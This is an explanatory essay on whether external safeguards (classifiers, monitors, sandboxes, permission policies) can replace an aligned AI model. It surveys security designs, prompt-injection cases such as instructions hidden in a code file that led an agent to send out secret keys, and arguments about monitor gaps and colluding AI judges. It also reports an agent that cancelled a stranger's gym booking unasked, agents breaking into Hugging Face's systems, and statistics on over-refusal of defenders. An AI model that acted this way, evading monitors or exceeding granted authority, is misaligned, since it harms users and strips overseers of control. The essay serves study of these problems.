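# Model Alignment and System Alignment: Can External Safeguards Replace an Aligned Model?

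## The model and the system around it

An AI product such as ChatGPT consists of a language model and the software around it, and its developer can work on safety in either. Training can make the model tend to decline harmful requests and keep to the task at hand. The surrounding software can screen the model's inputs and outputs, limit the tools it can use, and alert a person when something looks wrong. The large developers use both approaches. Researchers disagree about whether the software could ever make this safety training unnecessary. The question matters in practice because some companies publish their models for anyone to download, and users can then run them without the protective software.

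### What training puts into the weights

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the weights together make up the model. Anyone who has the file containing the weights can run or change the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers produce a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but no consistent tendency to help or refuse anyone. Post-training then shapes it for use. Much of this is fine-tuning, or further training on new data.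 In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises those they do not.

Alignment training is the part of post-training that aims to shape the model's behaviour, and its most familiar result is learned refusal. The developer trains the model on harmful requests until it is likely to decline them. *Safety Context Injection* (2026), a paper about defences that operate while a model runs, defines a model M with parameters θ (its weights) that turns an input x into an output y = M(x; θ). The paper describes alignment training as replacing θ with new values θ′ that make the model more likely to refuse unsafe inputs.

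A model trained to refuse a request will probably do so, but no fixed rule guarantees it. The refusal is stored in the same weights as everything else the model can do, and most of the knowledge from pretraining remains there. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that even methods designed to remove dangerous capabilities tend only to suppress them, and that determined users can restore them.

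Learned refusal can still be strong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, reports tests of the model with its production safeguards switched off. Astra resisted 97.3% of a fixed set of adversarial prompts that sought high-risk biological help, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted 5.8%. The gap overstates the progress, because OpenAI's automated attackers had built the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models.

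### One request through a hosted product

OpenAI describes Astra's safeguards in enough detail to follow a request through them. Suppose a user asks for help with a laboratory procedure involving a virus. The request first reaches the harness, the software that feeds a model its instructions and carries out its actions. The harness assembles the text the model will read: the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, then the conversation so far and the new message.

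The next safeguard is the classifier, a separate program that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or harmful and can block them. OpenAI uses two tiers. A fast classifier scans every conversation, checking only whether it involves biological, chemical or cybersecurity topics. Most everyday conversations don't need further checks. A slower model trained for the purpose reviews anything flagged, determines where the response falls in a list of threats, and blocks high-risk responses.

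The model writes its answer between the two checks on its text, and the model itself may refuse. OpenAI also trained a stricter refusal boundary into Astra, which OpenAI can turn on for accounts it considers risky.

If the request calls for an action, such as running code or sending an email, the model can only generate an instruction for it, which the harness then carries out or blocks. Tool restrictions apply at this stage. They are rules, permissions or sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) that limit what the model can do, whatever instructions it generates.

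A monitor watches the model's actions or written reasoning and raises an alert or stops the run. Astra's monitor reads both for signs that the model has gone beyond the user's instructions, for example by moving sensitive data or deleting files. It runs alongside the model and does not approve each step in advance, so harm can occur before it intervenes, as OpenAI acknowledges. For some requests that arrive without a persistent conversation record, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot link the requests or pause the work.

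The last safeguards apply to the user's account. Repeated warnings can lead to automated review, then human review, and in serious cases a ban. Account checks can also loosen the limits. Under standard access, Astra completes 2.4% of tasks that involve writing a demonstration attack for a software flaw, compared with 92% in OpenAI's programme for vetted security defenders.

### Where the line runs

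Model alignment means the model, as trained, tends to act as its developers intend. System alignment means the whole deployed product acts as intended, whether or not the model would do so on its own. An external safeguard is any protection outside the model's weights, such as a classifier, a monitor or a tool restriction.

A product can have one kind of alignment without the other. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write deployed behavior as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the weights, S is the software around them and C is the context of use. They imagine two medical tools built on identical weights. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask for the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends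 anything. Both tools would get the same result on a test of the weights alone.

Testing the surrounding software alone is not enough either. When Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three leading models the same instruction to help users check their answers, one model's score rose to the maximum and another's did not change. A safeguard that works with one model may therefore need to be tested again with another.

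The system prompt is the most common example of a component that is hard to classify as part of the model or part of the system around it. It lies outside the weights, but it works by changing how the model behaves. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported that the company blamed a faulty system prompt and not the underlying model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that xAI dated the change to a software update on July 7.

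OpenAI had faced a similar problem that April, when an update made its GPT-4o model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The first fix was a revised system prompt, according to an OpenAI employee quoted on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2025). The company also rolled the model back to an earlier version (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

Probes also blur the line between the model and the system around it. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal values the model computes as it works. Astra has probes for higher-risk uses. If the activations suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content, then either resumes or stops it. The probe depends on the model's internals, and OpenAI has to train a new one for each model. It still acts as a filter, since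 it doesn't change the weights and the operator can turn it off.

Steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to its activations while it runs, is harder to classify. Ziosi and colleagues list it among system-level controls because it needs no retraining. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*, list it among internal controls because it alters the model's own processing. Treating only changes to the weights as model-level settles most such cases, and is useful in practice because it distinguishes the controls that are copied with the model from those that aren't.

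### Four sources of harm

Safeguards differ in what they can do partly because harm has different causes. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish misuse, misalignment and mistakes, along with wider structural risks for which no single AI system is at fault. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the model to cause harm, such as by attacking a power company's computers. Misalignment is harmful behavior that no person asked for and that comes from the model's own goals or habits. In a mistake, the model does not know that its actions will cause harm. In the paper's example, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

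In a prompt injection, an attacker tries to take over a model's behavior by hiding instructions in material it will read, such as a web page or an email. Although this involves a malicious person, as misuse does, it needs its own category because that person is not the user, who is usually the victim. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these indirect attacks. About one in 480 succeeded, which may be tolerable for a chatbot but worrying for an agent that reads thousands of pages a day.

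Real incidents can involve failures of both the model and the system around it. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waitlist for a gym class. The agent found that the booking software did not check who was allowed to cancel a reservation, and it removed the first person on the waitlist. The user had not asked it to remove anyone, and the agent could not undo the removal. One could call this misalignment or a mistake, depending on what one thinks the model understood. Lu and Bengio fault both the model, for how it pursued the goal, and the system, for the missing permission check.

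| Safeguard | Misuse | Prompt injection | Mistakes | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Makes refusal of harmful requests likely | Teaches the model to disregard instructions from untrusted material | Helps a little, for example through a habit of asking before acting | Acts on the cause, if the training carries over to new situations |
| Classifiers | Block requests and answers that are recognisably harmful | Can flag suspicious instructions in what the model reads | Catch few, since a wrong answer seldom looks forbidden | Catch harmful text, but may miss harm done through ordinary-looking steps |
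| Tool restrictions | Limit harmful actions, but not harmful information | Limit what a hijacked model can do | Limit the damage | Limit the damage for as long as the restrictions hold |
| Monitors | Can spot a harmful pattern across many steps | Can spot actions unrelated to the user's request | Can stop some destructive actions | Can spot unauthorised actions, less reliably if the model conceals them |
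| Account checks | Exclude or slow down repeat offenders | Do little, since the account holder is the victim | Do nothing | Do nothing, since no user is at fault |

Tool restrictions have the widest reach over actions because they block an action regardless of why it was attempted, but they do almost nothing when a user only wants a written answer. Classifiers cover that case better, but they depend on the harm being recognisable.

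### Two meanings of "substitute"

In its weak sense, the claim that external safeguards can substitute for an aligned model means that they make a given model safe enough in a given deployment. In its strong sense, it means that safeguards would make any model safe, regardless of its goals.

Suppose that a model attempts something harmful in a share p of its tasks, and that safeguards stop a share c of the attempts. Harm then gets through in p × (1 − c) of the tasks. If c is 90%, a model that attempts harm in one task in 10,000 does harm in one in 100,000, while a model that attempts it in half its tasks does harm in one in 20. These figures are invented, but they show that success in the weak sense may depend heavily on a low p, and so on the model's own alignment. Success in the strong sense can't depend on a low p, and c can't be treated as fixed either, because a capable model trying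 to do harm would look for whatever the safeguards miss.

Much of the published work claims only the weak sense. Shah and colleagues, who combine alignment training with system-level security, say that their approach need not hold for arbitrarily capable AI. They plan for abilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale and leave stronger ones for later.

The strong sense is older. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the possible methods for controlling a machine far more intelligent than people into capability control and motivation selection. Capability control limits what an AI can do. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13*, its methods include boxing (limiting contact with the outside world), stunting (limiting abilities or information) and tripwires (hidden tests that trigger a shutdown). Bostrom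 also included incentives, which means placing the AI in surroundings where cooperation serves its own interest. Motivation selection shapes what the AI wants, for instance by writing values into it directly or giving it goals that concern only a small part of the world.

Today's sandboxes and monitors are forms of capability control, and alignment training is a form of motivation selection. According to the companion guide *Superintelligence 14*, Bostrom asked which set of methods suits the situation, rather than treating the two as rivals. The guide to capability control warns that boxing, stunting and tripwires may only delay the danger until someone less careful builds an AI without them.

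### Who can switch a safeguard off

A safeguard protects only against people who cannot remove it, and who can remove it depends on how the developer releases the model. With a hosted model, users send requests to the developer's computers and never receive the weights. Some developers also let customers alter a hosted model's behavior by fine-tuning it. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and change.

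| Safeguard | Hosted model | Hosted model that customers may fine-tune | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned refusal | The developer | The developer, and customers as far as the fine-tuning service allows | Anyone with a copy |
| Classifiers and monitors | The developer | The developer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Tool restrictions | The developer, and customers for tools they connect | The developer, and customers for tools they connect | Whoever runs the copy |
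| Account checks | The developer | The developer | Whoever runs the copy, if there are accounts at all |

The developer appears in every row of the hosted column, and developers do run models with protections reduced. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents being tested had broken out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later said that, judging by retrospective tests, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, adequate safeguards existed but were not in force where the harm began. In a separate evaluation that Lu and Bengio describe, the UK's AI Security Institute had the provider's cybersecurity classifiers turned off to measure the agents' full capabilities.

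Publishing the weights is a bigger change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall an open-weight model, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use it without being monitored. Theft has much the same effect, because a thief who copies a hosted model's weights gets the refusal behavior the model learned but none of the classifiers.

Even then, external safeguards remain useful. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has good reason to guard against prompt injection, mistakes and misalignment, and it can install classifiers, monitors and tool restrictions. Misuse is different, because the person the safeguards should restrain also decides whether to install them. The only protection the developer can supply against that person is what it builds into the weights, and further training can remove learned refusal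 too.

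## The case for placing safety in the system

Anyone who holds a model's weights can train away its learned refusal, so some researchers want the main safeguards placed where an attacker cannot reach them. But the best arguments for this position would hold even if refusal could not be removed. First, a perfectly obedient model often lacks the information it would need to recognize harm. Second, computer security engineers avoid making a system's safety depend on a part whose behavior nobody can guarantee.

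### What the model cannot see

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that a model can lack the information needed to tell whether a request is harmful. Their main example is phishing, in which a scammer's email lures someone to a harmful web page. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link. The harm comes from the linked page, which the model writing the email never sees. A marketing department might ask for much the same email, so a model would have to refuse to write emails altogether to guarantee that it never helped a phisher.

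Narayanan and Kapoor think jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into dropping its refusals, may be fixable. But a phisher doesn't need a jailbreak, because the request looks like any other. Users decide how much to tell the model about their purpose, so someone with a bad purpose can leave it out.

They apply the same reasoning to disinformation and biological weapons. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. A bioterrorist would mostly ask about ordinary laboratory work, so to guarantee that it never helped one, a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests.

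In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that access to personal information would help a model judge a user's intentions, but object that it would also expose that information to theft. An attacker can also split the work into ordinary tasks, such as collecting public profiles, choosing targets and writing friendly messages. Only the attacker's own software combines these tasks into an attack.

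A model that guesses at missing context will also refuse people it should help. Scale Labs found that a model was 2.72 times more likely to refuse network defenders' requests when the requests contained words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload". The pattern held even when users explained that they were defending a system. When Hugging Face was under attack in 2026, limits on cybersecurity work kept it from using OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models, according to *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website. A model may be right to ignore a user's explanation, since an attacker could type the same words. It helps to have evidence from outside the conversation, such as OpenAI's vetting of security defenders.

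Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defenses where attacks take place. These would include email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses to stop phishing, and screening of orders for materials used in biological weapons. A company that hosts a model can also review accounts after the fact. Its reviewers may have hundreds of queries, and sometimes an actual attack, as evidence, while a model has to judge each request as it arrives.

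"The system" here includes more than the software around a model. A classifier that reads only the request and the answer can't see the linked web page either, so the argument weakens the case for content filters as well as for learned refusal. The argument supports account reviews, and defenses run by email providers and laboratory suppliers that may have no connection with the AI company. Those outside defenses work equally well when the attacker uses an open-weight model. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan prefer them to restrictions on models, partly because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They concede that the transition won't be smooth by default, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

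### How far the argument reaches

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful regardless of how it is used, so they think it is important to train models to refuse such requests. They also make an exception for memorized copyrighted text. They originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the subject consented. They still think refusing to generate any nude images is a worthwhile tradeoff, unlike refusing to write any emails.

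That concession narrows the argument. Even if a model cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones of the same kind, refusing all of them may still be worthwhile. Suppose a share q of these requests come from people who intend harm, refusing a harmful request prevents harm H on average, and refusing a legitimate one loses a benefit L. Refusing them all is then worthwhile if qH > (1 − q)L. If q is one in 10,000, H has to be about 10,000 times L. Requests to write emails would probably fail this test, because scammers can write their own and refusing them prevents little harm. Requests for detailed help with making a virus more contagious might pass it.

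Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, argues in a reply called *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. O'Keefe considers blanket statements ruling out either unhelpful. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor say that aligning models is not useless. They still differ over how many exceptions there are, which depends on how much a model adds to what an attacker could get elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor judged in 2024 that information on creating pathogens was readily available online and that the hard parts were in the laboratory. Researchers have to make that judgment again for each stronger model.

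The 2024 essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect its argument to apply less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. In an earlier essay with the philosopher Seth Lazar, *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, they credited alignment training with preventing accidental harm. OpenAI's GPT-3, an early language model, would complete phrases such as "Two Muslims walked into a" with offensive stereotypes. Alignment training largely solved that problem, which made chatbots fit for public use. It also hinders casual troublemakers, who usually use finished products rather than installing or altering a model themselves. But an adversary with even a small budget can pay someone to train the refusals out of an open-weight model.

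Harm that starts with the model itself fits neither half of that division. Narayanan and colleagues set it aside because they expect well-resourced malicious people to be a threat well before any rogue AI. By 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had extended their conclusion to misalignment, writing in *AI as Normal Technology* that the primary defense "again, lies downstream". They reason that better cybersecurity and hardened infrastructure protect against an attack whether a person or an AI launches it. The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes that control without alignment is enough. The argument from missing context can't settle this dispute, because a model pursuing a harmful goal of its own would already know the purpose.

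### Treating the model as untrusted

Computer security offers a reason that does cover misalignment. An operating system limits what each program can access, in case the program is faulty or hostile. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers from Google, Nvidia, the security company Gray Swan AI and several universities propose treating the model inside an agent the same way. They want the same limits to hold whether or not the model has bad goals, has hidden flaws or is vulnerable to injected instructions. This proposal comes close to the strong sense of substitution, in which safeguards work whatever the model's goals, but it covers only actions and data flows that a written policy forbids.

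Their case against relying on the model is mostly historical. Attackers repeatedly got past the defenses that researchers built into image-recognition models, and the pattern has continued with language models. Extrapolating from this history, the security researchers conjecture, without proof, that persistent attackers will always defeat model-based methods of separating instructions from other material. They agree that model-level defenses can greatly reduce successful attacks, but do not want them to be the only barrier.

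The proposed design starts with a security policy, a set of explicit rules about what an agent may do and where data may go. Five older ideas from computer security make the policy effective.

| Idea | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted computing base | The parts that must work correctly for the policy to hold | The operating system and sandbox beneath an agent, but not the model |
| Reference monitor | The part that checks each requested action against the policy | A gateway that rejects an agent's request to delete a protected file |
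| Least privilege | Each part gets only the permissions its task requires | An agent that summarizes email can read messages but cannot send them |
| Complete mediation | Every request goes through the check, whatever route it takes | A download through a shared service faces the same rules as a direct one |
| Secure information flow | Restrictions stay with data after the agent has read it | An agent can use its owner's location to find a restaurant but cannot pass it to an unknown website |

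The researchers applied these and related principles to eleven real attacks on agents. In one, instructions hidden in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys and send them to an attacker. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but mistakenly allowed one without it. The researchers found that the agent had broader access to commands than it needed and that nothing kept secret data from leaving the machine. In all eleven attacks, they found a failure to control where information could go. They did this analysis in hindsight, and it doesn't show that anyone could have enforced the right rules without blocking useful work. But engineers could have fixed these failures without first working out how to make the model ignore the hidden instructions.

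Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, extend the missing-context argument to agents. They count an agent's action as going too far if it uses any authority the user has not granted. A command to delete a user's account contains no harmful text, and whether it does harm depends on what the user has authorized, which Li and Zhao say is absent from what the model reads. They conclude that training cannot build this kind of safety into the weights, and that an external monitor with a record of what the user has authorized has to enforce it.

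Some of Li and Zhao's evidence supports a weaker conclusion. In the studies they draw on, models trained to resist prompt injection failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the model without that training. One such model also carried out the harmful action in 78% of attacks that avoided suspicious wording. Yet in their account-deletion example, the original model refused, although it had no more access to A than the trained one. Evidently the original model had some ability to judge authority, and the extra training damaged it. Astra's strong results against prompt injection also suggest that training can do better than the defenses they examined, though those results come from a different test.

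A finding about models without such training supports them better. Leading models used only the authority they needed throughout the task in fewer than 15% of requests, even though nobody was attacking them. They tended to choose broad tools over narrow ones because the broad tools required fewer details. A monitor could block that choice whatever the reason for it. *Parallax* (2026) goes further. In its design, the component that reasons about actions cannot carry them out, and an independent validator sits between it and the component that can.

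### Why explicit rules appeal to engineers

The security researchers claim three advantages for explicit policies. People can interpret them, because each decision to allow or block an action follows from a stated rule. People can also check the policy and the software that enforces it against a specification, instead of only trying known attacks. Finally, people can tighten a policy step by step without losing earlier protection. If a new policy permits only actions that the old one permitted, everything the old policy blocked stays blocked, provided the rules keep their meaning and the enforcement stays correct.

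Training offers no such assurance, as Li and Zhao's evidence of damaged models shows. However, tightening a policy limits what an agent can do, and an agent with no permissions is secure but useless.

Dependability researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby reach a similar position from safety engineering. In their field, assurance means confidence, justified by documented evidence and argument, that a system has the critical properties it needs. Testing is not enough, because engineers also have to know how the system works and fails. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they explain that the traditional approach requires near-complete understanding of critical components, which is considered infeasible for AI.

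Bloomfield and Rushby apply this to language models in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025). Training teaches a model to suppress harmful and useless outputs, but it is bound to be imperfect because a model has huge numbers of rare defects. A product built around a model therefore cannot "be assured, without some form of external checking". They say engineers should pursue the safe use of AI rather than try to make the AI itself safe.

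Bloomfield and Rushby's argument is most convincing for systems with a specific purpose. Engineers can identify the hazards of a logistics system, decide how dependable it has to be and design checks to match. For a general agent that might do any office task, Bloomfield and Rushby admit that correct behavior is hard to specify or check. They also concede that the checker will probably involve AI. They want it to differ from the system it checks and to be demonstrably more reliable, but if nobody fully understands the checker either, demonstrating its reliability raises the same difficulty. This gets easier only if checking the work is simpler than doing it. They are concerned with systems only a little more powerful than those of 2025, since they considered human-level general AI remote.

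### What a policy can miss

Even a perfect monitor enforces only the policy it has. The security researchers acknowledge that enforcing a policy doesn't establish that it captures what people meant, and they call this an open problem. The problem would remain even if they are right that better enforcement could have contained the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A phone app's developer can list its permissions in advance because the app performs a fixed set of tasks, but an agent gets a new task from each user, often a vague one, and may discover what it needs only while working.

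Before software can enforce an instruction such as "do not share sensitive data", someone has to decide which data is sensitive and who may receive it. In the researchers' ideal test, the instruction and the formal policy would allow and forbid the same actions in every situation the system could reach. Nobody can check this directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous. A second language model could write the policy or judge each action, but the trusted computing base would then include the kind of component the researchers set out not to trust. Designs such as CaMeL, which runs a model's plans through an interpreter that enforces a policy, still need someone to supply the right policy.

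Information-flow rules have a related weakness. A model mixes everything it reads, so for now it is safest to assume that its output could contain any of it. After an agent reads one confidential email, the software may have to treat everything the agent then writes as confidential. The researchers suggest controlled exceptions, which somebody also has to authorize.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accepts that safety training alone leaves nothing to stop a bad action once the model has chosen it. But it adds that a filter on physical movement can't recognize when handing someone a knife is dangerous. It proposes combining several external checks, some on the robot's plans and others on its motion.

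*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) raises a more basic objection. A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each piece of text, but with external memory and a harness it can, in principle, run any program. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether its behavior has a given nontrivial property. The paper concludes that nobody can decide, certify or enforce the safety of such agents after the fact. The objection is strongest against sweeping guarantees, such as a promise that an agent will never cause harm. It is weaker against a monitor that blocks one forbidden command, because the monitor doesn't need to predict the rest of the agent's behavior.

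The agent that removed a stranger from a gym waitlist shows how much rules can miss. A policy that let it manage bookings on the gym's website might well have allowed the cancellation. A narrower policy could have prevented it, but only if someone had foreseen the problem. When a policy permits both a harmful action and a harmless one, the outcome depends on which the model tends to choose. The security researchers themselves note that a well-behaved model can reduce the burden on the other defenses.

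## The case that only an aligned model will do

A gap in a policy does limited harm if a model stumbles into it now and then. It does much more if the model looks for gaps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, and Nick Bostrom both concluded that restrictions alone could not permanently hold a sufficiently capable AI with harmful goals. Their reasoning, with additions by later writers, rests on five premises:

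1. External safeguards block the harms that their designers foresaw.
2. A capable agent with a bad goal searches for whatever the safeguards left open.
3. The more capable the agent is, the more openings it can find.
4. A judge able to recognize every harmful plan would have to be about as capable as the agent.
5. That judge would have to be aligned too, so the original problem returns.

If all five premises are true, external safeguards can't replace alignment in the strong sense, which requires them to work whatever the model's goals are. But the premises show only that some AI in the system has to be aligned, and that could be the judge rather than the model doing the work.

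### Blocking one plan at a time

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. It describes an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first the AI tells jokes and takes out the garbage, but as it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. When the programmers penalize that, it turns to cocaine. When they penalize every drug they can list, it plans research into a new one. When they forbid it to administer drugs at all, it plans to pay people to administer them.

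In round i, the AI's preferences are a function Uᵢ, and people dislike the plan that scores highest, Xᵢ. The programmers add a penalty Pᵢ, so the new function is Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ. The AI then behaves acceptably until it becomes capable of new plans. The highest-scoring plan is then Xᵢ₊₁, which resembles Xᵢ but differs just enough to avoid the penalty.

Yudkowsky expects this pattern when an AI is searching for plans that meet some criterion, there are too many similar plans for people to list, and people have failed to specify exactly what they value. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet these conditions, because a programmer who forbids the center square can check that no other square works the same way. Chess has far too many positions to check, but programmers can define a win exactly, so they don't have to keep patching the goal.

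The programmers in this story are changing the AI's own goals rather than building a sandbox around it. The same reasoning applies to external safeguards, because a search that finds one plan blocked moves on to the next, whether the obstacle is inside the model or outside it. But it applies equally to alignment training that corrects one bad behavior at a time, so learned refusals may be as easy to get around as a filter. The story therefore supports getting the underlying goal right.

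It also shows that the first premise is too broad. Yudkowsky himself advises letting an AI act only within approved categories, rather than anywhere outside a list of prohibitions. An external permission system can do this too, by blocking every action it doesn't explicitly permit, including those nobody imagined. But an agent can still do harm with permitted actions, like the cancellation that moved a user up a gym waitlist.

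The gym case also bears on the second premise, about searching, because the agent's goal was harmless and it still found and used a weakness in the booking software. Current agents often try another route when one fails, so some searching happens without any bad goal. A persistent bad goal is worse because a model with one could behave well under observation and wait for a better opportunity. In misuse, the model needs no goal of its own because a person supplies the goal and the persistence.

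In a comment on the Arbital entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether anyone would build the AI in the story. He thought a design that maximizes something and rules out bad results with improvised penalties was "totally doomed", and he expected sensible developers to try other designs. Yudkowsky suspected that advanced agents would end up maximizing something anyway. Today's language models have no explicit goal for programmers to patch, which fits Christiano's expectation. But developers train them with rewards for completing tasks, which encourages the kind of search Yudkowsky had in mind.

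### More capable agents find more openings

Bostrom doubts confinement partly because it trades off against usefulness. *Superintelligence 13* explains that a boxed AI has to interact with the world to be useful, and that small interactions are hard to eliminate. Limiting its information may not help much, because a strong AI could infer a lot from very little. A companion guide, *Superintelligence 20*, summarizes Bostrom's conclusion that capability control is a short-term measure and that people will eventually have to select an AI's motivations.

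In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why external safeguards should become harder to rely on as AIs become more capable. He describes two ways in which an AI's plans for gaining power could exceed human abilities. People might be unable to think of a plan beforehand and so couldn't prepare for it. They might also be unable to recognize it as harmful while the AI was carrying it out, so monitoring wouldn't help either. Because AI abilities are uneven, an AI could reach this point in one field while remaining ordinary in others.

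Some early readers of Bostrom thought the worry was exaggerated. The science writer Brian Clegg suggested that Bostrom had thought too little about simple measures such as shutting down the power station. The technology writer Kevin Kelly expected people to reprogram any AI whose decisions they disliked. Both measures would work only if people noticed the problem in time, which is doubtful if they can't recognize the AI's plan.

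A better reply is that defenders improve too. A more capable agent finds more of the existing openings, but defenders can use AI to find and close them first. Carlsmith suggests testing an escape route one step at a time, so that testers learn whether each step works without permitting a real escape. If they find no route, that is only modest evidence that none exists, since the AI might think of something they missed. The third premise therefore depends on whether the agent's ability to find openings grows faster than the defenders' ability to close them.

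### Who checks the judge

Recognizing a harmful plan is usually easier than inventing one. An auditor can spot a payment to a fake company without being able to devise the fraud. For this reason, Carlsmith considers monitoring easier than removing every opportunity for harm in advance. So a monitor may be less capable than the model it watches. The fourth premise fails wherever people can recognize all the model's harmful plans. Cryptographers have proved a related limit for filters that use less computation than the model they guard, but their proofs concern worst cases.

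A capable judge can still be too expensive or too slow. If it checks a random share s of an AI's actions, the chance that it checks none of the k actions in a harmful plan is (1 − s)ᵏ. When it checks 10% of actions, that chance is about 73% for a plan of three actions and about 4% for a plan of 30. Even if the judge does check one of the plan's actions, it may do so after the damage is done. Carlsmith thinks that plenty of computing power could largely solve both problems once trustworthy automated judges exist.

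The fifth premise concerns that trust. Following other researchers, Carlsmith calls a judge "trusted" if people can assume it isn't scheming against their safety efforts. Humans and weak models such as GPT-4 qualify, but another copy of the monitored model does not, because it might let a harmful action through. Developers can test such a judge by planting harmful outputs to see whether it flags them. Carlsmith would not rely on this test against a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly everything), which might find ways to collude that people couldn't detect. The problem of superhuman plans would then apply to the judge as well.

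Yudkowsky had a similar objection to plans that set several AIs against each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Researchers have shown formally how programs could cooperate reliably even if they play only once. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* takes this as a sign that superintelligences could probably coordinate against the people relying on their rivalry.

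But developers trust a weak judge because it is too limited to plot, whether or not it has good values. Its job may also be narrower than the agent's, and a system that pursues no goals and only estimates whether an action is dangerous might be easier to make trustworthy than one that runs a company. Carlsmith hopes that people working with weaker or specialized AIs could provide trusted oversight for each stronger generation. The regress would then end in a smaller alignment problem. For superintelligence, Carlsmith thinks this requires a mature science of shaping AI motivations, and views plans that need robust restrictions without trusted superhuman help "with a lot of skepticism".

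| Premise | For today's models | Needs superhuman ability? | Needs a persistent bad goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards block foreseen harms | True of lists of prohibitions, less so of lists of permitted actions | No | No |
| The agent searches for openings | Partly true, within a task | No | Only for a search that continues across tasks or hides from observers |
| More capable agents find more openings | Plausible wherever people can't check every option, unless defenders keep up | Only for openings that people could not find | No, though such a goal makes openings more dangerous |
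| The judge must be about as capable | Often false, given enough time and context | Yes, in the form that rules out human judges | No, though concealment makes judging harder |
| The judge must itself be aligned | Often false, because people and weak models can serve | Yes | Yes, since the worry is that judge and agent are both scheming |

The argument is therefore much stronger as a forecast about superintelligence than as a description of current products. The premises about searching and finding openings already apply in part, but the premises about the judge apply only when people can no longer follow a model's plans.

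### What containment leaves undone

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects to relying on external control even where it works. *AI control* is research on safeguards meant to prevent disaster even if a model deliberately tries to defeat them. Its supporters concentrate on the first AIs able to transform research, which they hope will help make later ones safe. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth (2025) argues that most of the risk comes from later, stronger AI, and that the main job of the early systems is to help work out how to align it.

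Wentworth expects AI models to fail at alignment research even without scheming, by producing what he calls slop, meaning work that looks right but isn't. Researchers can't safely test an alignment method by building a superintelligence, so they could accept a faulty method, believe they had solved the problem and go ahead. Monitoring for sabotage wouldn't catch the error, because there would be no sabotage to find.

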